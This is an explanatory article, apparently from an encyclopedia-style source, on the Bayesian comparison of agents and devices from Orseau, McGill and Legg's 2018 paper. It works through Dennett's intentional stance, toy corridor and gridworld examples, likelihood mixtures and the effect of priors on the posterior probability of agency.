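# Agent or device: Bayesian comparison of goal-seeking and mechanical explanations of behaviour

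## The intentional stance and the idea of comparing explanations

The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices is a method for estimating, from behaviour alone, how probable it is that a system pursues a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed it in *Agents and Devices*, a paper from DeepMind and the University of Sussex. In their terms, an agent is a system that an observer describes by a goal and a way of choosing actions that serve it, while a device is a system that the observer describes directly by a rule that gives the next output from past inputs and outputs. The observer records what the system does, works out how well each kind of description would have predicted it, and then calculates the probability that the system is an agent using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. This probability is relative to the observer, so someone with different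 background knowledge can watch the same system and reach a different one.

The idea behind the method comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. People follow physical laws just as planets do, so those laws cannot separate agents from everything else. Dennett looked for the difference in how observers explain and predict behaviour.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Orseau and colleagues start from three cases in Dennett's essay *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), but replace his game-playing computer with a Go program.

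Newtonian mechanics explains the flight of a thrown stone much better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. Newton's laws predict its parabolic path directly, whereas a desire to reach the ground is compatible with many other paths. To account for the parabola, one would have to add further desires about speed and curvature until the list amounted to a restatement of Newtonian mechanics.

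Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because neither a mechanical description nor a goal-based one has much of an advantage in length or accuracy. The rule "If the temperature is below the set point, start heating" is a complete mechanical description, and the goal "Keep the temperature near the set point" takes about as many words.

The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network receives a board position and returns a move. It can play at a high level even without the tree search that the full program uses to look ahead, so it is as reactive as the thermostat. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numerical weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts a lot. A purely reactive mechanism can therefore still be usefully described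 as an agent, because the choice depends on how the two descriptions compare and does not require finding anything like deliberation inside the machine.

### Dennett's stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer determines the thing's physical state and applies the laws of nature. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. For example, most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer attributes beliefs and desires to the thing and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

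Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess computer. Predicting its moves by tracing the electrical currents through it would be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The best programs had also become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program text. An opponent does better to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expect the computer to play it. Dennett conceded that an observer who plays worse chess than the computer may fail to find the move it will play. Predicting behaviour from a goal can take a lot of calculation, even when the goal is short to state.

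Predictions from the intentional stance can also be partly successful. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett pointed out that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who takes the intentional stance often cannot predict the next move but can rule out most of the alternatives. A probabilistic comparison counts this partial success because it scores each description by the probability it assigned to what happened.

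The intentional stance lets an observer make predictions about people, animals and chess computers that they could not otherwise have made. It can also be applied to a lectern in a lecture hall, by supposing that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this counts as a successful prediction, then everything is an agent and the word is useless. Dennett replied to this objection that the beliefs and desires add no predictive power here, because everyone already knew the lectern would stand still and the mental states were chosen to fit.

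That reply seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett took up a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which vastly more intelligent Martians predict every human movement from physics alone. They would see a person as an engineer sees a thermostat. Dennett thought people would still be believers from the Martian point of view. A stockbroker, for example, can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with practically the same effect on the market. Martians who computed each movement without noticing what the movements have in common would miss a real regularity. Dennett held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or decline it, but that its success or failure, once adopted, is an objective fact.

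Dennett described intentional systems in different ways. In 1971 he held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour; ten years later he emphasised objective patterns. A third passage, which the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), makes a comparison. It says that some computers are intentional systems because the intentional stance is the way to predict them "most efficiently". This comparative version is the best suited to calculation. It also helps to exclude thermostats. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objected that Dennett had counted thermostats as intentional systems too easily, and proposed that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test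 because its episodes are all alike and one mechanical rule already covers them.

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance. Their "device" is somewhat broader than Dennett's physical stance, since any rule from inputs to outputs qualifies, whether or not it mentions physics. The thermostat's rule about heating, for example, arguably describes its design. In practice, they compare explanations that mention a goal with explanations that do not.

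### Patterns as short descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used information to explain what it means for one description to predict "more efficiently" than another. He printed six frames of 900 dots, all from the same program, which drew alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots and then added a varying amount of random noise. Any frame can be sent by transmitting the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be sent in fewer bits by stating the pattern and listing the dots that break it. As the noise grows, the list of exceptions gets longer, and for the noisiest frame the pattern saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

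Several patterns can be real at once in the same data. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each prediction. Both make money. Dennett thought no general fact settles whose pattern is better, because that depends on how much errors cost and how much effort the bettor can put in.

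The same trade-off holds between stances. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer on a grid of about ten trillion cells. The rule predicts every cell without error, but an observer who used it would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to learn the next move. An observer who recognises the computer as a chess player can work out a likely move in their head, but will sometimes be wrong. Dennett holds that physical predictions beat intentional ones wherever the two conflict, but that the computation they require is usually impractical.

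One of his footnotes anticipates a central feature of the Bayesian method. Suppose somebody claims to describe the noisiest frame briefly by naming it "F" and sending only that letter. This works only if the receiver already has a list of named frames. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and those names would have to be as long as the dot-by-dot lists they replace, so a scheme flexible enough to fit anything saves nothing on average.

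### What goal inference takes for granted

Computer scientists had a well-developed technique for one half of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning studies how a system can learn or compute actions that earn it a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and infers the reward, or goal, that would make sense of them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the idea in 2009 to infer people's intentions from their movements. But the technique assumes that there is a goal to find, so it would assign one even to a marble rolling down a slope. Orseau and colleagues observed that it does not settle whether the observer should treat the system as an agent at all, and they set out to provide a way to decide.

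The 2018 preprint by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg grew out of a 2016 workshop on mathematical and philosophical conceptions of agency. McGill, who usually publishes as Simon McGregor, organised the workshop and published *The Bayesian Stance* in 2017. He has since continued related work on what he calls "as-if agency". In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether true agency requires something more. They also insist that mechanical and goal-based descriptions are two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. The 2018 method does make them compete, which is defensible if its result is taken to show only which description predicts better for a given observer. On that reading, a high probability of agency does not mean that the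 system lacks a mechanism.

### The vocabulary of the calculation

A small invented example can introduce the concepts. A toy robot stands in the middle of a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 9, with a balloon at each end. At every step it moves one cell left or right. Its trajectory is the record of its inputs and outputs.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history. "Move right with probability 0.9 in every cell" is a policy, and so is "move right in odd cells and left in even ones". Agents and devices both have policies, but the observer writes a device's policy down directly and derives an agent's policy from a goal.

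The derivation needs a model of the situation, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (here the nine cells), a set of actions (left and right), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the robot reached cell 6 doesn't affect what each action does there.

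Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the balloon in cell 9, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. If the robot goes right from cell 5, it arrives on the fourth step, after three steps of delay, and the reward is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If it first steps left, then turns round, it arrives on the sixth step and the reward is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Moving right is therefore the best action. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 1, so the detour would not count as a mistake.

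Suppose the robot moves right four times and reaches the balloon in cell 9. One explanation is an agent with that balloon as its goal and an error rate of 0.1, meaning that it takes an action that is not best for its goal one time in ten. The likelihood is the probability of the four moves under this explanation, 0.9⁴ = 0.656. For a device that moves by the toss of a fair coin, the likelihood is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The Bayes factor is the agent explanation's likelihood divided by the device explanation's, here 10.5.

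How much this should change the observer's belief depends on the prior, the probability the observer gave each explanation before seeing any moves. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the agent explanation, meaning its probability after the evidence, is 0.91. An observer who started with a prior of 0.1 for the agent ends with a posterior of 0.54.

Likelihoods shrink quickly as trajectories grow, so it is convenient to work with their negative natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. A lower value means a better prediction. The value is 0.42 nats for the agent above and 2.77 for the coin-tossing device. The difference, 2.35, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Nats and Dennett's bits are units of the same quantity (one bit is about 0.69 nats), because a hypothesis that predicts a record well also permits a short encoding of it.

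Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same arithmetic to compare only goals. If the robot's goal were the balloon in cell 1, all four moves would be errors, with a likelihood of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Given equal priors, the posterior probability that the goal is the balloon in cell 9 is then above 0.999. It would be just as high for a marble that made the same moves by rolling down a sloping floor, because the method doesn't consider any hypothesis without a goal.

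### Why flexible explanations pay

So far the observer has compared the agent only with a coin. The device "always move right" predicts all four moves with certainty, so its likelihood is 1, higher than the agent's 0.656. For any trajectory in which the robot never makes two different moves from the same cell, some device that assigns a fixed move to each cell will fit perfectly. If the observer picked the best-fitting device after seeing the moves, the device would fit better than the agent nearly every time.

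But the observer did not know in advance which device to expect. The observer should therefore fix a hypothesis class, the set of all devices considered possible, and average their predictions, weighted by their priors, to form a mixture. The robot has to choose a direction in seven cells, so there are 2⁷ = 128 devices with a fixed move for each cell. Only 8 of them move right in all four of the cells that the robot passed through. If all 128 have equal priors, the average likelihood is 8/128, or 0.0625. That is no better than the coin, because the class contains every combination of moves and all of them are equally probable before the first observation.

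The class of agents is much smaller, with only two members, one for each balloon, both with the error rate of 0.1. The average of 0.656 and 0.0001 is 0.328, about five times the figure for the devices. The agent explanation is therefore better supported, even though the best single device fits better than the best single agent.

A more flexible explanation can still have the higher likelihood. Suppose the robot goes back and forth between cells 5 and 6 for eight moves. A quarter of the devices move right in cell 5 and left in cell 6, so the device mixture has a likelihood of 0.25, and it would keep that likelihood however long the robot continued. The likelihood drops only once for each cell, when the observer first sees which way the robot moves there. For an agent with either balloon as its goal, half of the moves are errors, and each further error lowers the likelihood again.

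| Trajectory | Agent mixture: likelihood (cost) | Device mixture: likelihood (cost) | Posterior probability of agency, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves right, to the balloon | 0.328 (1.11 nats) | 0.0625 (2.77 nats) | 0.84 |
| Eight moves back and forth | 0.000066 (9.63 nats) | 0.25 (1.39 nats) | 0.0003 |

The marble on the slope is still a problem, because its four moves to the right also give it a 0.84 posterior probability of being an agent. The cause is the observer's list of devices. Somebody who knows about slopes would not spread belief over 128 arbitrary rules, and might consider only the rules that everything rolls right or that everything rolls left. The average likelihood of those two rules is 0.5, which is higher than the agents' 0.328 and lowers the probability of agency to 0.40. Newton's laws narrow the options for the stone in the same way, but on a larger scale,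 leaving an observer few paths to consider besides the parabola.

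## How the posterior probability of agency is computed

The calculation starts from a trajectory, which depends on where the observer draws the boundary between the system and the rest of the world. If the system is a car alone, the turns of the steering wheel are inputs, and the car responds to them by a simple mechanical rule. If the system also includes the driver, the inputs are the road and the traffic, and the goal of reaching a destination may best explain the turns. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has already identified the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, a paper on when a physical system counts as a rational agent, Biehl and Virgo (2022) point out that a general theory may also have to explain how to pick a candidate system out of a universe.

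At each time step, the system receives an input x and returns an output y. The observer scores each output given the inputs and outputs that came before it, so the score doesn't depend on future inputs. McGregor and colleagues impose the same restriction on their own models and call it the causality condition.

### Two mixtures and one formula

Each device d in the observer's hypothesis class has a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The device mixture M_d is the weighted sum of the devices' likelihoods:

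M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to the whole sequence of outputs, given the inputs. The agent mixture M_g has the same form, except that each agent g combines a goal with a way of choosing actions:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_g · g(y | x)

In the gridworld experiments, M_d averages over rules that react to the system's immediate surroundings, and M_g averages over four balloons and a range of error rates. Orseau and colleagues then combine the two mixtures into an overall mixture M_s, with a weight of one half each:

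M_s = ½ M_d + ½ M_g

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of agency as the agents' share of this total. The halves cancel:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

For the robot that moved right four times, the posterior probability of agency is 0.328 / (0.0625 + 0.328) = 0.84. This assumes prior probabilities of 1/2 for both agent and device. An observer who thought agents were rarer would assign a lower prior to the agent and a higher one to the device.

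The observer computes the posterior probability of any single device or goal in the same way, multiplying its likelihood by its prior weight and by one half, then dividing by M_s. The goal of reaching the balloon in cell 9 gets 0.84, which is nearly all of the probability assigned to agents. The device "always move right" gets 0.02, although it predicted every move with certainty. Seven other devices also get 0.02 each, because they differ from it only in cells the robot never visited.

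### From costs to probabilities

It is often easier to work with odds, the probability of an agent divided by the probability of a device. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into an addition:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + (cost of M_d − cost of M_g)

The comparison uses the negative log likelihood of the actions under each explanation, measured in nats. With equal priors, the prior log odds are zero, so the posterior depends only on the difference between the two values. If an observer gives the agent a prior of 0.1, the prior log odds are −2.20, and the agent mixture must predict the actions better by 2.20 nats to reach a posterior of 0.5.

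| Device cost minus agent cost (nats) | Odds for an agent, equal priors | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1,097 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

*The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, reproduces Kass and Raftery's widely used verbal grades for evidence. They call odds between 3 and 20 "positive" evidence, odds between 20 and 150 "strong" and higher odds "very strong". In nats, the boundaries are about 1.1, 3 and 5.

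In one gridworld trajectory, the system goes straight to a balloon. The trajectory's negative log probability is 18.16 nats under the device mixture and 11.31 under the agent mixture. The difference of 6.85 nats gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent. Orseau and colleagues report the posterior probability of agency as 1.00, but because rounding hides so much near 1, they also give the negative logarithm of each posterior. When one explanation is much more probable than the other, this value for the less probable one is almost exactly the difference between the two negative log probabilities.

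### Updating after each action

The observer can update the posterior after each action. Each mixture predicts the next action by taking a weighted average of its members' predictions. After the action, members that predicted it well gain weight within their mixture, and the log odds change by the logarithm of the ratio between the two mixtures' predictions. The product of each mixture's predictions is its likelihood for the whole trajectory, so the final posterior is the same as if it were computed once at the end.

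| Move to the right | Agent mixture's prediction | Device mixture's prediction | Change in log odds (nats) | Posterior probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.82 | 0.50 | +0.49 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.89 | 0.50 | +0.58 | 0.74 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.59 | 0.84 |

The first move is no evidence for agency, because one goal predicts a move to the right and the other a move to the left, so the agent mixture gives both moves equal probability. But within the agent mixture, the move raises the weight of the balloon in cell 9 from 0.5 to 0.9. From then on, the agent mixture makes confident predictions that turn out to be correct. The device mixture can't do this, because under it the robot's move in cell 5 gives no information about its move in cell 6. If the third move had been to the left, contradicting the agent mixture's confident prediction,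 the posterior probability of agency would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.26.

### One good device among many

The formula compares the average likelihoods of two classes, so an excellent hypothesis can lose because the others in its class fit poorly, as "always move right" does in the corridor. In their conclusion, Orseau and colleagues describe the method roughly as finding the best goal and the best device and comparing their likelihoods. This is looser than their formulas and would give a different answer here. Comparing only the best agent, with a likelihood of 0.656, and the best device, with a likelihood of 1, would put the probability of agency at 0.40. Some researchers do compare only the best members of each class. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), which fits behavioural models to large language models, compares the best Bayesian variant with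 the best non-Bayesian one. When the classes differ greatly in size, as they do in the corridor, that approach needs a separate penalty for flexibility, whereas averaging already includes one.

The penalty is limited because a mixture's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of its best member by at most the negative logarithm of that member's prior weight. For one of 128 equally weighted devices, this limit is 4.85 nats, however long the trajectory. If a device keeps predicting better than the agents, the posterior will therefore eventually favour the device explanation.

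Suppose the observer puts the robot back in cell 5 after each run, and it goes right every time. After the first run, all the devices still consistent with its behaviour predict the same further moves, so the negative log-probability of the behaviour under the device mixture stays at 2.77 nats. The agent models still allow for an error on one move in ten, so each further run adds about 0.42 nats to their negative log-probability. The posterior probability of agency falls to 0.60 after four runs and 0.49 after five. After these twenty moves without an error, the robot looks slightly more like a device than an agent, because this observer expected an agent to make occasional errors.

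### Only the outputs count

Both mixtures give the probability of the outputs, given the inputs. The formula omits the probability of the inputs, which depends on how the world responds to the system. As long as the world would respond to a given action in the same way under either explanation, this probability is the same for both and cancels.

Reaching the goal therefore does not in itself make the robot more likely to be an agent, for example if a gust of wind blew it into the balloon. Nor would the probability of agency fall if the robot kept choosing the best action for its goal but never arrived because of bad luck. Steps at which both mixtures make the same prediction, like the first move in the corridor, also leave the probability unchanged.

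The formula also has no term for the mechanism that produces the behaviour. One robot might plan its route while another replays a recorded list of moves. If their inputs and outputs are identical, an observer with the same priors for both must give them the same posterior. Knowledge of a system's internals can affect the posterior only through the priors or the choice of hypothesis classes.

### Only two explanations

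The overall mixture assumes that either the agent mixture or the device mixture explains the trajectory. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for Bayesian inference, notes that posterior probabilities for models generally presuppose that the true model is one of those under consideration. If it is not, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the less bad explanation can receive a much higher probability than the other.

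Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 5, moves right twice and then left twice. It goes right from cell 6 on one visit and left on another. Each of the 128 devices makes a fixed move in each cell, so none of them can produce this behaviour and M_d is zero. The posterior probability of agency is therefore exactly 1, even though the agents also predict the moves poorly. Two of the four moves are errors for either goal, and M_g is only 0.0081. A fair coin would give the same moves a probability of 0.0625, almost eight times higher.

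Orseau and colleagues avoid the zero by letting their devices err too, but they keep the assumption behind it. When they made the system move at random in the gridworld, both mixtures predicted it poorly, yet the device mixture still had a posterior of 0.92. An observer should therefore check how well each mixture predicts the behaviour compared with plain guessing, as well as how much better one predicts it than the other. Adding the coin as a third explanation in the corridor, with equal priors for all three, would give the coin a posterior of 0.89 and the agents 0.11.

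### The same comparison in cognitive science

Psychologists routinely include a model that chooses at random, like the coin. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026), 60 people chose between two buttons 300 times. In each block of 30 trials, one button paid out with a fixed but unknown probability and the other with the complementary probability, so participants had to learn which was better. The study compared three models of their choices. A Bayesian learner weighs all the evidence in the block, a Rescorla–Wagner learner corrects its estimate by a constant fraction of each error, and a null model presses at random. Each model's score was the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to each press, given the earlier presses and rewards. Reversing the sign of this score gives the model's log loss in nats.

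The study scored each learner by its log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, minus a penalty for each free parameter. This score, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over all parameter values. With 300 trials, the penalty is 2.85 nats per parameter. The Bayesian learner explained 44 participants best, and the Rescorla–Wagner learner explained the other 16.

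Ostwald and colleagues also tested the comparison by simulating choices from each model and checking whether the method identified the right one. It mostly did, but it selected the null model when more than about 40 per cent of a simulated learner's presses were on the button it had not chosen. They then simulated choices from the models selected for the real participants. The simulated players picked the better button more often than people did in the first trials and less often after the tenth. A posterior probability could not have revealed this misfit, because it only ranks the candidate models against each other. Both learners in the study try to earn rewards, so the study compares explanations of how people pursue a goal. Orseau and colleagues use much the same statistics to test whether the explanation needs a goal at all.

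### Probability and degree

A posterior of 0.84 measures how strongly the evidence favours describing the robot as an agent rather than a device, not how much of an agent it is or how dedicated it is to its goal. The posterior generally moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, even if the system's behaviour stays the same.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of the extent to which a system can be seen as pursuing a goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal it pursues. It names the 2018 paper as the closest earlier work, but differs in using causal models and a different model of how an imperfect agent behaves. The measure is the average advantage, in nats, of the best goal-based prediction over random guessing. In the paper's example, cheese appears at random to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards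 it with probability 0.8. This mouse scores 0.19, and a mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Suppose an observer calculates a posterior for each mouse, comparing a cheese-seeker whose skill matches the mouse's with a device that tosses a coin. If the less reliable mouse goes to the cheese in 8 trials out of 10, its posterior probability of agency is 0.87. After 40 out of 50 it is above 0.999, as is the perfect mouse's. The observer is then practically certain that both are agents, although one is still much more consistent than the other. The scores of MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the two mice, but their baseline is random behaviour, so a high score doesn't show whether a mechanical rule would have predicted the mouse's behaviour just as well.

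Orseau and colleagues intend the posterior as a measure of support for describing a system as an agent. Parts of their derivation refer to the probability that an agent generated the trajectory, which makes agency sound like a hidden fact about the system. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they start from the premise that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, and present the posterior as "subjectively how much sense it makes" to call the system an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of how goal-directed a system is are no more objective, since they too show only how well a formal model fits the system. They ask, for instance, whether a mouse that wants cheese together with olives, but never cheese alone, wants cheese. Someone has to decide this before calculating either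 the posterior or a degree of goal-directedness.

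## How the device explanation is scored

Before calculating the likelihood of the device mixture, an observer has to decide which devices are possible. Under Orseau and colleagues' general definition, a device is any function from the history of inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. An agent's policy is also such a function, so the definition alone can't separate the two explanations. The distinction depends on which functions the observer includes and how much prior weight each one gets.

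The set of all computer programs would be the most inclusive choice, but nobody can compute its mixture exactly. Orseau and colleagues used a much smaller class in their experiments, whose likelihood can be calculated by counting actions.

### The context table

The experiments take place in a gridworld, a simulated maze made of square cells. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) have fixed positions in the maze.

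A device's only input is the kind of cell in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), where "in front" means in the direction of its last action. The device's next action depends on this input and the last action, which together form the context. Six kinds of cell and four last actions make 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four actions to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

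Orseau and colleagues give the example of a device that moves along walls. Its 24 entries fit into a shorter table because it treats balloons like empty cells.

| Last action | Next action with a wall in front | Next action with an empty cell or a balloon in front |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | Up |
| Down | Right | Down |
| Left | Down | Left |
| Right | Up | Right |

In a rectangular room, a triangle with this table moves up until it meets a wall, turns left, follows the wall to the corner, turns left again and continues anticlockwise around the room. (Orseau and colleagues describe a similar run in words as turning right at walls, but every turn in their table is to the left.)

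Orseau and colleagues let a device depart from its table occasionally by giving each context its own set of four action probabilities. Their formula averages over all possible sets of probabilities, including those with no preferred action, so the class also includes a device that chooses among the four directions at random in every context. This makes the class broader than its name, "ε-deterministic", suggests, since the name implies a preferred action and an occasional error.

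### From counts to a likelihood

Suppose the system visits a context T times and moves up a times, down b times, left c times and right d times. A device that gives these actions the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ in this context assigns the whole sequence a probability of

p₁^a · p₂^b · p₃^c · p₄^d

The observer doesn't know the four probabilities, so the mixture averages this expression over all of their possible values. Orseau and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every combination of four probabilities that add up to 1 is equally likely. The average is a standard integral with an exact solution:

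likelihood for one context = 3! · a! · b! · c! · d! / (T + 3)!

The factor 3! = 6 makes the prior add up to 1. Orseau and colleagues write the prior density as 1, but their final formula includes the factor.

The prior also treats the contexts as independent, so the likelihood of the whole trajectory is the product of the likelihoods for each context, and its negative log-likelihood in nats is the sum of theirs. A context that the system never visits has a likelihood of 3!/3! = 1, so it adds nothing to the sum. The observer can therefore average over every device using only the counts from the visited contexts, without listing any devices.

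*A Natural Law of Succession* (Ristad, 1995), a report on predicting symbols from their past frequencies, gives another way to reach the same number. It treats all possible sets of counts as equally likely, and then treats all orders of the actions with those counts as equally likely. For six visits there are 84 possible sets of counts. If the system always moved left, there is only one order, so the likelihood is 1/84 and the negative log-likelihood is 4.43 nats. If it moved up twice, down twice and left twice, there are 90 orders, so the likelihood is 1/(84 × 90) = 1/7,560 and the negative log-likelihood is 8.93 nats. Regular behaviour is assigned a higher likelihood because its counts can occur in fewer orders.

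### What learning costs

The same likelihood also comes from predicting one action at a time. At each visit, the mixture gives an action the probability

(times the system has taken this action here + 1) / (visits so far + 4)

This is Laplace's law of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century. The table applies it to a context where the system always takes the same action.

| Visit | Probability of the action | Cost of this visit (nats) | Total cost (nats) |
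|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.47 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 6/9 | 0.41 | 4.43 |
| 10 | 10/13 | 0.26 | 5.66 |

The total after T visits is the logarithm of the number of possible sets of counts, (T + 3)(T + 2)(T + 1)/6. It reaches 12.1 nats after 100 visits and 18.9 after 1,000. Each visit adds less than the one before, but the total has no upper limit.

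The limit of 4.85 nats from the corridor example doesn't apply to the gridworld. The gridworld prior spreads its weight over a continuous range of probabilities, so no single device has any weight of its own. The mixture always assigns some probability to an exception, however regular the behaviour has been.

One of the published trajectories runs in circles for 25 steps. If it visited four contexts 6, 6, 6 and 7 times and always took the same action in each, its score would be 3 × 4.43 + 4.79 = 18.08 nats. Orseau and colleagues report 18.01 and don't publish the counts, so the actual visits must have differed slightly from these. A mixture of only the deterministic tables would have added 1.39 nats for the first visit to each context and nothing afterwards, for a total of 5.55 nats. The other 12.5 nats come from allowing for irregular behaviour.

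In return, an exception adds only a small penalty. If the system takes the same action on six visits to a context and a different one on the seventh, the negative log probability of those seven moves is 6.73 nats, compared with 4.79 if all seven were the same. The mixture of deterministic tables would give the moves with the exception a probability of zero.

### The random run worked through

Orseau and colleagues give the full counts for a run in which the system chose its actions at random for 100 steps. The counts add up to 99, presumably because the first step has no previous action and so no context. Only eight of the 24 contexts occurred, because the triangle never had a balloon in front of it.

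Take the context with a wall in front and "right" as the last action. The system visited it ten times and never moved up, but moved down twice, left five times and right three times. The formula gives

3! · 0! · 2! · 5! · 3! / 13! = 1/720,720

The negative logarithm of this is 13.49 nats. The table shows the same calculation for all eight contexts, next to the negative logarithm obtained by giving each action a probability of 1/4 every time.

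| In front, last action | Up | Down | Left | Right | Device mixture (nats) | Plain guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, down | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 20.82 | 20.79 |
| Empty, left | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 24.10 | 22.18 |
| Empty, right | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 24.28 | 23.57 |
| Empty, up | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 24.10 | 22.18 |
| Wall, down | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 22.36 | 20.79 |
| Wall, left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8.93 | 8.32 |
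| Wall, right | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13.49 | 13.86 |
| Wall, up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.56 | 5.55 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 22 | 27 | 141.64 | 137.24 |

The total of 141.64 nats is exactly the figure that Orseau and colleagues report for the device mixture.

Plain guessing does 4.40 nats better, although the class contains a device that guesses. This is because the mixture also gives prior weight to many devices that predict patterns the system doesn't follow, and only data can reduce that weight. The mixture beats guessing by about 2 nats in the last context, where the system happened to move right all four times. It treats a chance streak the same way as a rule, and by the fourth visit it gave "right" a probability of 4/7. It loses to guessing by about the same amount in each of two other contexts, where early streaks or gaps shifted its predictions towards an imbalance that didn't continue in the system's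 later moves.

### Other priors for the same table

The uniform prior assigns low probability to regular behaviour, even though it seems neutral. Most simple mechanical rules would make the system take the same action on all of its first six visits to a context, but before the first visit this prior gives that outcome a probability of only 4/84, or about 5 per cent.

Ristad criticises Laplace's law because most real sequences use only some of the available symbols, while the uniform prior assigns much of its probability to sequences that use the rest. He extends the criticism to models that keep separate counts for each state, as the context table does for each context. When he compared eight prediction rules on a standard set of data-compression test files, Laplace's law performed worst overall.

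His alternative assumes that a sequence is equally likely to use one, two, three or all four of the available symbols. After six identical actions, it gives the same action a probability of 0.95 on the next visit, compared with 0.70 under Laplace's law. With the visits assumed above, the circling run would have a negative log probability of 10.8 nats instead of 18.1.

A smaller change is to add one half, instead of one, to each count. *Sparse Sequential Dirichlet Coding* (Veness and Hutter, 2012) attributes this rule to Krichevsky and Trofimov. It puts more prior weight on devices that strongly prefer some actions, which improves the score for regular behaviour and worsens it for irregular behaviour. Under this rule, the negative log probability would be 13.9 nats for the circling run and 146.5 nats for the random run.

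That is enough to reverse a published result. The agent mixture assigns the random run a negative log probability of 144.11 nats, so its posterior probability would rise from 0.08 to 0.92 if nothing else changed. The random system would then look like an agent only because the observer expected devices to be more regular.

Even adding one half can leave too much probability on actions that never occur. Veness and Hutter point out that a context often allows only a few of the possible symbols. In English, almost nothing but "u" follows "q". They tested this with sequences of 100 symbols drawn from only 5 of 26 letters. The add-one-half rule needed 236 bits on average when it allowed for all 26 letters and 194 when restricted to the five that occurred. Their rule, which sets aside a shrinking probability for symbols that haven't occurred yet, needed 211 without that restriction. But when the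 sequences drew on 18 of the 26 letters, their rule needed 411 bits and the add-one-half rule needed 397. No prior is best for every kind of behaviour, though the differences per context are smaller with four actions than with 26 letters.

### What the table cannot express

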